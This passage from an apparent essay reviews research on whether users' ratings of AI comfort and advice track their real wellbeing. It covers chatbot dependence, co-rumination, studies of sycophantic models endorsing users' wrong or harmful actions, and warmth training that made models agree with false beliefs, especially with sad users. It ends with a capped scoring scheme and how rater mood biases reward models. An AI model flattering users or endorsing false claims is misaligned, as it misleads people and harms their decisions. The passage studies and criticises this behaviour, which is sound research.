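Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers didn't assign the extra time, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. Those who saw it as a friend socialized less, while those who thought it showed concern for them socialized more. A single satisfaction score would combine these views of the chatbot, even though they were linked to different outcomes.

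Two other 2026 studies looked at what chatbots may displace. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people and were less lonely, both at the end of the break (p = 0.03) and two weeks after they resumed using AI (p = 0.02). Most of them had used AI for work and chores, so this is evidence about asking a machine instead of a colleague for help, not about seeking comfort. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to keep using the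 service.

Chatbots designed for therapy have done better. *The Digital Mirror* describes a month-long trial by Heinz and colleagues in 2025, which tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 patients who had depression, anxiety or other conditions. Patients who used it improved more than those on a waiting list. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several universities who used a wellbeing app gained in mindfulness and flourishing over a semester, but their depression, anxiety and stress, which were mostly mild at the start, did not improve. That trial also used a waiting list, so some of the gain could have come from having any kind of support, or from expecting to feel better.

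Alliance and later functioning can also improve together. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that users of the therapy chatbot Ash reported a stronger alliance, more satisfying relationships and more activity over the study. People often start using such an app when they feel at their worst, so some improvement was likely anyway.

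### Support that keeps distress going

Suppose the woman phones a friend every evening, and they go over what her brother said, what he must have meant and what he may do next. Psychologists call this co-rumination, which *Problem Talk in Adolescence* describes as talking about problems at length, rehashing them, speculating about them, encouraging each other to continue and dwelling on bad feelings. Adolescents who co-ruminate more tend to have closer and better friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety, both at the time and later.

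Distressed people have more problems to discuss, which could explain part of this. But *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* suggests that the talk itself could also prolong distress by keeping attention on the problem, which comes to seem larger and harder to solve. The talk also increases anger, sadness or nervousness during the conversation, particularly when neither friend tries to change the subject or find a solution. Liu and colleagues doubted that comfort alone would improve a help-seeker's feelings for long, so when they designed ESConv, they trained supporters to move on from comforting to suggesting what the person might do.

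If that account is right, the wording of a rating question matters a lot. The woman might give her friend the highest rating for support even if she ended the call angrier than she began it. A question about her distress before and after the call would reveal the change.

Support doesn't have this effect on everyone. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* found that support was associated with a relative increase in depressive symptoms over time in pairs of friends who started with more symptoms, and a relative decrease in other pairs. The paper only suggests co-rumination as an explanation. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* notes that co-rumination helps some adolescents and harms others, and that it can also raise the best friend's symptoms. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive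 symptoms* found that it may protect socially anxious adolescents from depressive symptoms.

Most of this research is about teenagers and their friends. A chatbot that responded to every retelling of the quarrel with more sympathy and another question might have the same effect on an adult, and it would keep responding after a friend had tired of the subject. But that is a guess, and the trials above did not measure co-rumination.

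### When relief is all that someone wants

The woman could object that she wasn't asking to feel better next month. She has a job interview at nine in the morning and reasonably wants to stop crying and sleep. When a nurse talks kindly to a patient during a painful change of dressing, the kindness succeeds if it makes the pain easier to bear, whether or not the patient is happier four weeks later. The woman didn't ask for help repairing her relationship with her brother, so a supporter has no reason to withhold comfort because it wouldn't do that.

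The trials give little reason to overrule her judgment of a single evening's conversation. In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, one conversation had no effect on emotional or social health a month later, whichever version of the AI people talked to.

Her choice on one evening doesn't show what is good for her over a month. Each reply might comfort her very well, yet she might still end the month worse off than if she had gone out twice to see a friend. By then, she may also want the chatbot partly because she has been using it. Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally wanted a human. They also analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the one that Fang and colleagues reported, and found that daily personal conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI. She remains the best judge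 of whether tonight's reply comforted her, but to judge the month she would need to look back on all of it, including the evenings out that she gave up.

### Reading the recipient's rating

A single score for a comforting reply can combine several of the reports below, which are evidence of different things even when the recipient is honest.

| What she reports | About comfort tonight | About her wellbeing later |
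|---|---|---|
| She is less distressed than before the reply | Settles that it comforted her, if the reply caused the change | Little evidence |
| She felt heard | Settles that she felt heard, but not that anyone listened | Little evidence |
| She and her therapist work well together | Some evidence | Modest evidence |
| She found the supporter likeable | Some evidence | Little evidence |
| She expects to feel fine in a month | None | A prediction to check in a month |
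| She wants to talk to the supporter again | Some evidence | Neither good nor bad by itself |
| She added a star to be polite | None | None |

The condition in the first row is the cause test from the previous section.

A user's wish to return doesn't prove that she benefited, though companies may be tempted to treat it as proof because they can count returning users without asking them anything. In the British Columbia trial, the students paired with another student became less lonely and were also the most likely to carry on after the study. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier AI made people want more AI companionship without improving their health. To find out whether a returning user has benefited, someone has to ask her about the rest of her life, such as how often she sees her friends and whether she can get to sleep when the chatbot is down.

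## Advice: approval that comes apart from the advisee's interests

When the woman asks whether to send her message, she has to rate the reply before she finds out how her brother will take it. She can check the correction herself, but she probably can't reliably tell good advice about him from bad, since she needed to ask.

She does have an opinion, and an adviser who shares it may seem competent as well as pleasant, just as the employee who praised the reorganization might seem to his manager. The adviser has also heard only her side of the quarrel. Even one who reasons well from what she wrote may endorse a plan that looks foolish once her brother has given his side.

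An invented example shows how much the timing of a rating can matter. Suppose 60% of the plans that people bring to two advisers are sound. A careful adviser correctly judges 80% of the sound plans and 80% of the unsound ones. An agreeable adviser approves every plan, and so is right about 60% of them. People who rate the advice immediately give 9 out of 10 if the adviser approves their plan and 6 if not. The careful adviser approves 56% of the plans and averages 7.7, while the agreeable one averages 9. Suppose the same people instead waited for the results, then gave 9 for advice that proved right and 3 for advice that proved wrong. The careful adviser would average 7.8 and the agreeable one 6.6.

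### Endorsing and critical replies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models endorse what users do and tested how endorsement affects the people who receive it. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

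Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did across general requests for advice and Reddit posts. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points. In the general requests, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models were 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed 51%, while the human figure was zero only because the researchers had chosen posts with a verdict against the poster. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

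Three experiments with a total of 2,405 people then compared endorsing replies with critical ones. Two of them used written scenarios in which participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants were not told the forum's verdict. They read either a reply that endorsed their actions or one that said they were in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and answered questions about the conflict and the reply.

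In the third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o in a live chat of eight rounds. All had been through something very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. According to a 2025 preprint of the work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the model had instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

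The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were after an endorsing reply than after a critical one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Vignettes, warm or neutral style | Vignettes, labelled human or AI | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
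| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. After receiving them, they felt 25 to 62% more in the right and were 10 to 28% less willing to make amends by apologizing, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

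The replies changed people's views of the conflict more than their opinions of the adviser. In the first experiment, endorsement raised the quality rating by about two thirds of a point and people's belief that they were right by two points. Two advisers can therefore get similar ratings but leave their clients with very different beliefs.

### Warmth and apparent objectivity

The first vignette experiment also varied the style of the replies. GPT-4o rewrote each one to sound like a close friend while keeping its content, and participants read either the warm or the neutral version. Warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. It hardly affected their ratings either, although endorsing replies raised trust in the adviser's integrity by less when the replies were warm.

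This supports separating acknowledgment from endorsement. If the results apply to the woman, a coolly worded "you were right" would mislead her about as much as a friendly one, so making a model less friendly would not solve the problem.

In the second vignette experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the replies higher and trusted them more when they believed a person had written them, but endorsement affected their view of the conflict just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

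The effect was stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective. An endorsement can easily sound objective, and participants rated endorsing and critical AIs as equally objective. In one example from Stanford, a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model answered that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

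It is less clear that the replies influenced people because they seemed objective. People could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading the reply, and some may have called it objective because it had already convinced them. Those who trusted the adviser's objectivity may also have taken criticism more seriously, which would widen the gap between the two groups even if endorsement affected them no more than it affected others.

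*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute with an endorsing AI. Some saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning with a list of the harms. The labels changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them. This is some evidence that knowing an AI is sycophantic isn't enough to protect people.

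### Were the endorsed users wrong?

We can call the higher ratings a mistake only if the endorsing replies were worse advice, and we can't tell from the live chats whether they were. Nobody heard the other side of the conflicts or independently judged who had been right, and the models took their assigned position whatever the user had done. The researchers also deliberately chose conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either person.

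If half of the participants had been in the wrong, the model that condemned everyone and the model that endorsed everyone would have misjudged the same number of people. If most had been in the right, the endorsing model would have given better advice and deserved its higher ratings. Participants who had done nothing wrong would have had no reason to apologize, so being less willing to apologize would not have been a mistake for them.

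The vignettes are stronger evidence because each has an outside verdict, but that verdict came from Reddit, and other people don't always share it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people Reddit posts for which both the top comment and an AI model had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants agreed with that verdict 62% of the time and disagreed 27% of the time. The four vignettes may be more debatable than most, since Cheng and colleagues picked conflicts on which GPT-4o and Reddit disagreed.

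The experiments also had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of each difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues note that people often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit endorsement. All the participants lived in the United States. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, the computer scientist Mikel Galar calls the evidence solid but wants to see it repeated with more diverse samples.

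In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an endorsing version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, made by adding a second step that removed endorsing language from its replies. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions. The endorsing version scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel validated and recognized. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant.

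In another experiment, 500 people tried an endorsing, a neutral and a challenging version, and 54.6% chose to continue with the endorsing one. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

Many people seem to like an endorsing adviser without thinking it better informed. A single question about quality, like the one Cheng and colleagues asked, can't distinguish liking an adviser from thinking it well informed. But liking the adviser still affected people's plans. In a three-week trial, participants who talked to the endorsing version found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice. The researchers had chosen topics on which users were considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as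 neglecting their sleep, so following the endorsement could harm them.

A further experiment with 1,099 people suggests that criticism, and not only endorsement, may have produced some of the differences in Cheng and colleagues' results. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the endorsing version blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral version, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The comparison with the earlier results isn't exact, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

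### Measurements of newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and developers have since released several generations of newer models. Later studies also use better comparisons than Reddit. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people on Reddit are expected to be argumentative.

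Maier and colleagues had people decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The AI explicitly or implicitly endorsed 87% of the people it advised, and the human advisers endorsed 47%. Both very rarely challenged anyone outright. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the humans wrote 65, so the humans had less opportunity to endorse anything. No amount is the correct one to give to charity, so the endorsements may have been warranted.

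Isley and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depends on who is asking. They described the same conflicts to models twice, once as told by the user and once in a neutral account by a third party. A score of 0.5 means the user's telling makes no difference, and a higher score means it helps the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, one of the 11 models in the earlier study, scored 0.56.

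Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a harder version of this test. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts, with each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. In 25% of the pairs, the model told both people that they were not in the wrong. Both answers may sometimes be correct, since two reasonable people can quarrel.

The high rate of endorsement and the scores near 0.5 come from different models and tasks, but one model could show both. A model that is lenient with everybody will endorse users often without favouring them, because it will be just as lenient when a third party describes the conflict. It may still tell a user "you did nothing wrong" more often than it should.

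Participants in Maier and colleagues' study rated the quality of the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher than that of the human advice. Yet when the advisers suggested an amount to donate, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so the recommendations can hardly explain the higher ratings. Participants' final choices didn't differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The AI gave more facts and reasons, which may have been useful, but it was also more agreeable, and the more an adviser seemed to agree with participants, the less manipulative they thought it was.

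Naveed and Fain instructed one version of their model to put accuracy before agreement. People who discussed public policy with it rated it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction, on five-point scales, than people who used the unmodified model. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The modified version gave the right final answer to about 82% of the questions, compared with about 60% for the unmodified version. The ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks, so these results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The instructions may also have made the model's manner less pleasant.

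Other participants used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Higher approval therefore does not always mean better results, even when the more pleasing adviser does no detectable harm.

### Patients and students

Researchers in medicine and teaching have also measured satisfaction and results separately. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton and colleagues analysed a national survey that asked American adults how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them time. Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent about 9% more on health care. They were also 26% more likely to die at any given time during the follow-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 53%. This may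 be because doctors who want to please patients agree to unnecessary tests and treatments.

But seriously ill people may get more attention from their doctors and be more grateful for it. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for differences in health, and the association persisted when they left out the sickest patients, but no survey records everything a doctor can see. Manary and colleagues (2013), in *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes*, argued that ratings are more informative when patients rate a particular visit or stay soon afterwards. A 2013 review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. The evidence from patients therefore doesn't show that satisfaction is bad for health, and on the whole it suggests the opposite.

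The evidence from students is better because the researchers controlled the teaching method. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in a Harvard physics course to a polished lecture or a class in which they worked on problems together. Both covered the same material, and the groups swapped methods for a second topic. Students scored almost half a standard deviation higher on a test after the problem-solving class, but they felt they had learned more from the lecture.

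Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a fluent lecture makes a subject seem easy, while students who struggle with problems notice how much they don't understand. Beginners can't easily tell that the struggle is helping them. The test came straight after the class, so it didn't measure how much students remembered months later.

A university could stop cookies from raising course ratings by keeping them out of the classroom, but it couldn't remove the lecturer's fluency, which was part of the teaching. Reply B may be at a similar disadvantage because its most useful sentence is also the one that hurts to read.

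### Correct agreement and advice that people follow

Agreement can still be good advice, since many plans are sound. In the invented example, the careful adviser is right 86% of the time when agreeing with people and 73% of the time when disagreeing, because most of the plans were sound. It therefore makes sense to trust this adviser's approval more than their objections. People go wrong only if they give the same trust to the agreeable adviser, who would have approved any plan.

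Pleasing advice also has a practical advantage, since advice can't help people who ignore it. Isley and colleagues took replies that told a poster they were in the wrong and had AI models reword them to show more understanding of the poster's view, without changing the verdict. Participants rated the reworded versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who believed the poster was in the wrong felt the same way, so the preference didn't come only from siding with the poster.

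Rewording model-written replies added only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already more considerate than the human-written ones. This may also be why warmth made so little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where even the neutral replies followed GPT-4o's style.

Isley and colleagues measured what onlookers expected, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured what users intended, so neither study establishes that people follow pleasant advice more often. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized AI models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on matters such as health and careers after 20-minute conversations. According to that work's title, the advice "does not improve their well-being". But people don't follow all AI advice. In an experiment that *Tailored to you* also cites, they seldom adopted moral advice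 that came with bad reasons.

Suppose kindness does make people more likely to listen, and 100 people with unsound plans consult the careful adviser, who warns 80 of them. If a quarter of them would heed a blunt warning and half would heed a kind one, kindness saves 20 more people from a mistake. The agreeable adviser saves nobody, however willingly people follow the advice, because that adviser tells them to do what they already planned to do. Similarly, Reply B's pleasant tone makes it more useful to the woman if it leads her to take out the accusation, while Reply A's pleasant verdict makes it more harmful if she sends the message because she likes that verdict.

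## Requests that ask for both comfort and advice

Suppose the woman says in one message that she feels awful tonight, includes her draft, and asks whether to send it. Many requests combine a need for comfort with a need for advice like this, and others don't say what the person wants. Someone who writes "My brother has stopped speaking to me" could want comfort, advice or both.

### Matching the help to the problem

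Cutrona proposed an "optimal matching model", which specifies the support that best protects people's health after different stressful events. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, citing a 1990 paper by Cutrona and Russell, explains that support should help people cope only as far as it matches the demands of their problem. Advice is supposed to suit problems that a person can still do something about, and emotional support those that they can't. The woman has both kinds of problem, since she can change her message but can't make her brother speak to her tonight.

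In *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021) tested a similar idea about emotions. They reasoned that advice should help with anxiety, because anxiety is a response to a threat that one may still be able to avoid. Emotional support should help more with sadness, which is a response to a loss that one can't undo. They asked 100 people to write about one event that was making them anxious and another that was making them sad, and to rate from 1 to 9 how helpful each kind of support would be. Another 88 people read some of these accounts and rated what would help the writer.

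| Who rated, and which event | Advice | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, anxious event | 7.05 | 6.93 |
| Readers, anxious event | 7.91 | 6.78 |
| Writers, sad event | 6.43 | 7.11 |
| Readers, sad event | 6.68 | 7.99 |

The readers expected a much closer match between emotion and type of support than the writers did. They thought advice was clearly better for anxiety, while the anxious writers wanted comfort about as much as advice. An adviser who guesses from the text that somebody needs only practical help may leave out the comfort they also wanted.

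Shu and colleagues had strangers write replies to 131 people who were either anxious about money or sad about losing a close relationship. Each reply suggested ways to change the situation or a different way of seeing it. Replies that matched the emotion scored about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale, and still scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher a month later. However, the initial difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for traits such as anxiety and empathy (p = 0.01, versus 0.09 unadjusted). They had planned this adjustment, but the evidence for matching is still fairly weak.

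Requests for both comfort and advice may be hardest to answer when the person is angry. In two experiments in *Sense or sensibility?* (2017), people imagined telling a friend about something upsetting and rated four possible replies. One offered comfort, one offered a more positive view of the situation, and two offered both in different orders. People liked the positive view on its own least, especially when the story was meant to make them angry or sad. In the first experiment, angry people preferred comfort alone to comfort combined with a more positive view. The paper suggests that angry people feel certain somebody else is to blame, so they would rather have their view supported than challenged.

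If that is right, the woman may want a correction least when she is angry enough to send a false accusation. But the participants only imagined being angry, and the replies offered them a brighter outlook rather than a factual correction.

### Comfort before advice

A supporter who offers both also has to choose which comes first. In Bo Feng's "integrated model of advice-giving", the supporter comforts the person, asks about the problem and only then gives advice. Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested the model on 572 American and 540 Chinese students. Each imagined having failed an important exam or being underpaid in a part-time job, and read a conversation about it with a friend. Each problem had 11 versions of the conversation, in which the friend gave the same advice but differed in whether they also offered comfort or asked questions, and in what order.

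| Where the comfort came | Quality of the advice (1 to 7) | Intention to follow it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| After the advice | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No comfort | 5.15 | 4.81 |

Asking about the problem before giving advice also raised the quality rating, to 5.76, compared with 5.21 when the friend asked nothing. Asking afterwards didn't help.

The full three-step order scored 5.68 for quality, compared with 5.14 for the version in which the questions came before the comfort. But if the groups were of similar size, Feng's averages imply that the other two versions with comfort before advice scored about 6.1, so the case for starting with comfort is stronger than the case for the whole sequence. *Sense or sensibility?* found only a small preference for comfort first in one experiment, mainly in a story about a generally bad day, and none in the other. The replies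 in those experiments offered a new perspective instead of advice, so the results don't directly conflict with Feng's.

*Explaining the Effectiveness of the Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions* found that comfort improved the same advice partly because the advice then seemed to show more regard for the recipient's "positive face", roughly the wish to be approved of. In *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes*, MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2017) studied 228 people who discussed a current problem with a real friend. Better emotional support was linked to better outcomes for the advice because recipients thought the advice was more polite and had better content. Friends who are good at comforting may also give better advice, but that can't explain Feng's result.

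In Feng's study, sentences that weren't advice raised participants' ratings of the advice's quality by more than half a standard deviation. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since a friend who listens and asks questions is more likely to have understood the problem. But even when raters score comfort and advice separately, the comfort may still affect the advice score.

### Warmth without endorsement

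In Feng's experiment, the scripted friend offered comfort by acknowledging the participant's feelings, supporting their perspective and encouraging a positive outlook, so the experiment can't show whether acknowledgment alone would have worked as well.

Other evidence suggests a reply can be warm without endorsing anything. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and endorsement independently, and Isley and colleagues made critical replies more considerate without changing their verdicts. In both studies, a model reworded replies that already had a verdict.

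A model may do worse when it has to reach its own verdict while being warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o write warmer versions of ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations with people. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

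The rewriting instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Under these instructions, GPT-4o had to keep all facts unchanged while adding empathy and reassurance, acknowledging the user's feelings, and using the tone of a trusted friend.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, before and after warmth training. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points in medicine. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

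The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user said they felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm model said it was sorry they felt that way and agreed that the Earth was flat.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
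| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, but sadness made it 60% larger. The warm models therefore became less reliable with sad users, the people for whom somebody might want a warm model.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Three models were trained on cold, concise versions of the same conversations, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations was not enough to cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on one test. Their answers were shorter, but their error rate was still 7.0 points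 higher after adjusting for length.

### Why training may change both

A writer can decide on a verdict and then choose a tone, but training changes a model's general tendencies and has no built-in way to keep the two separate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from.

Suppose that in those conversations, people who reply warmly to someone who is mistaken agree with them 60% of the time, while people who reply coolly agree 30% of the time. A writer who wants to disagree warmly can imitate the other 40% of warm replies. But if training makes a model more likely to use warm wording and does nothing to keep its verdicts the same, the model may also move towards agreeing 60% of the time. The rewritten training examples kept their original content, but probably few of them involved correcting an unhappy user, so the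 model got little training in how to do it.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The rewrites may also have softened some answers. The researchers checked only 50 rewrites, and even if all 50 were accurate, as many as 6% of the rest could have changed in meaning.

Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm, accuracy often fell, though less and not as consistently than after training. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) replies that the problem is warmth applied to everything. In its tests on GPT-4o-mini, an instruction to be warm all the time lowered accuracy on medical questions by about 3%, while one that limited warmth to suitable moments and warned against sycophancy gave one of the two best scores.

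But on the paper's sycophancy test, the model was sycophantic more than 89% of the time, whatever its instructions. It also didn't reliably identify when warmth was needed. The instructions therefore did much more to preserve its medical knowledge than to protect users from its sycophancy.

These experiments used fairly old models, and developers of newer ones may have found better methods. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Based on the rewording studies, developers might also have a model reach its verdict first and adjust the tone afterwards.

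### A score with a cap

A reply to a mixed request needs two ratings from people with different knowledge. The woman rates how much the reply comforted her. Someone who knows the facts of the quarrel but has no stake in it rates the advice, preferably without seeing the comforting sentences, which could raise the advice score too. Both use a scale from 0 to 10.

We could take the average, but then a very comforting reply could make up for bad advice. The total therefore needs a cap:

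Total = w × comfort + (1 − w) × advice, but no higher than the advice score if that score is below 5.

The share of the total that depends on comfort is w. Suppose the woman gives Reply A 9 for comfort and Reply B 6, because B's correction stung. The other rater gives A 2 for advice, because A approves a message with a false accusation, and gives B 9. If the woman had given each reply a single overall rating, she might have given A 9 and B 5.

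| Method | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating by the woman | 9 | 5 |
| Equal weights, no cap | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Equal weights, with cap | 2 | 7.5 |
| 80% comfort, no cap | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% comfort, with cap | 2 | 6.6 |

Her single rating ranks A first, while the two-part score with equal weights ranks B first even without a cap. The cap changes the ranking only when comfort has more than 70% of the weight. At 80%, for example, A would rank first without the cap despite its poor advice.

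Bad advice should cap the total even though poor comfort doesn't, because Feng's results suggest that comfort makes people more willing to follow the advice that comes with it. If the advice is unsound, comforting words can make the reply more harmful, so it would be odd to let them raise its score without limit.

The cap can turn a one-point difference in the advice score into a much larger difference in the total. With equal weights and 10 for comfort, advice that scores 4 gives a total of 4, while advice that scores 5 gives 7.5. The raters should therefore agree in advance on what counts as unsound, such as relying on a false claim or recommending something likely to harm the person. If competent judges disagree about whether the woman should have lent her brother the money, a reply that takes either side shouldn't trigger the cap. The false accusation should trigger it, because whether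 the accusation is false doesn't depend on anyone's views about family loans.

### Who decides what kind of help she wanted

The woman, rather than the designer of the score, should arguably choose w, the weight given to comfort. She knows what she came for, and Shu and colleagues' readers were poor at guessing what the writers wanted.

She should choose it before she sees a reply, though. Otherwise, annoyance at B's correction may lead her to say that she only wanted comfort.

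The person asking can choose the task, but that choice doesn't determine whether the advice is sound. A client can tell an accountant to look only at this year's tax return, but can't decide whether the figures add up. Similarly, if the woman decides that comfort is worth 80% of the score, this will change B's total but not whether the accusation in her draft is true.

If she asks only for comfort, there is no advice to score, so her comfort rating is used on its own. If Reply A still volunteers that her message is fair, that is a separate fault, just as the kind untruth about her brother was.

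The choice may be easier if she doesn't need both kinds of help at once. If she can leave the message until morning, a reply could comfort her tonight and suggest going through the draft together tomorrow. If she is about to send it, the reply has to include the correction.

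## What happens when a model is trained on ratings shaped by feeling

The woman's top score for Reply A does little harm if nobody acts on it. But a developer may collect thousands of preference labels from people like her, with slightly too many favouring replies like A. How this affects the finished model depends on what the reward model learns from the labels and how hard the developer then trains the language model to score well.

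### Adding the rater's state to the formula

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add the rater's state, s, which includes the rater's feelings and attention:

P(A preferred to B, given s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

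Here r(A, s) is how highly a rater in state s values Reply A. A rater who values both replies equally chooses A half the time, and one who values A higher by 1 chooses it 73% of the time. The reward model has no information about s, so it learns a single score for each reply, and these scores have to fit the average of the probabilities across the raters' states.

A mood that raises a rater's opinion of both replies equally doesn't change which one they prefer, so it doesn't affect the label. The small mood effects that survived replication were found when people judged one thing at a time, so they may largely disappear when raters compare two replies.

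A mood can affect a label if it changes the rater's opinion of one reply more than the other. For example, an irritable rater might resent the correction in Reply B that a cheerful rater would take well. If the raters' moods are unrelated, these shifts largely cancel out, as they do when people rate one thing at a time.

Differences in raters' moods can still weaken a clear preference. Suppose reply B should lead by 1, but irritable raters see no difference between the replies and cheerful raters give B a lead of 2. With equal numbers of each, raters choose B 69% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model infers a lead of 0.8 instead of 1.

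A shift in judgment that many raters share doesn't cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. Suppose such a reply would normally win half of its comparisons, but strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the reply's probability of being chosen in those comparisons by 0.15. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise.

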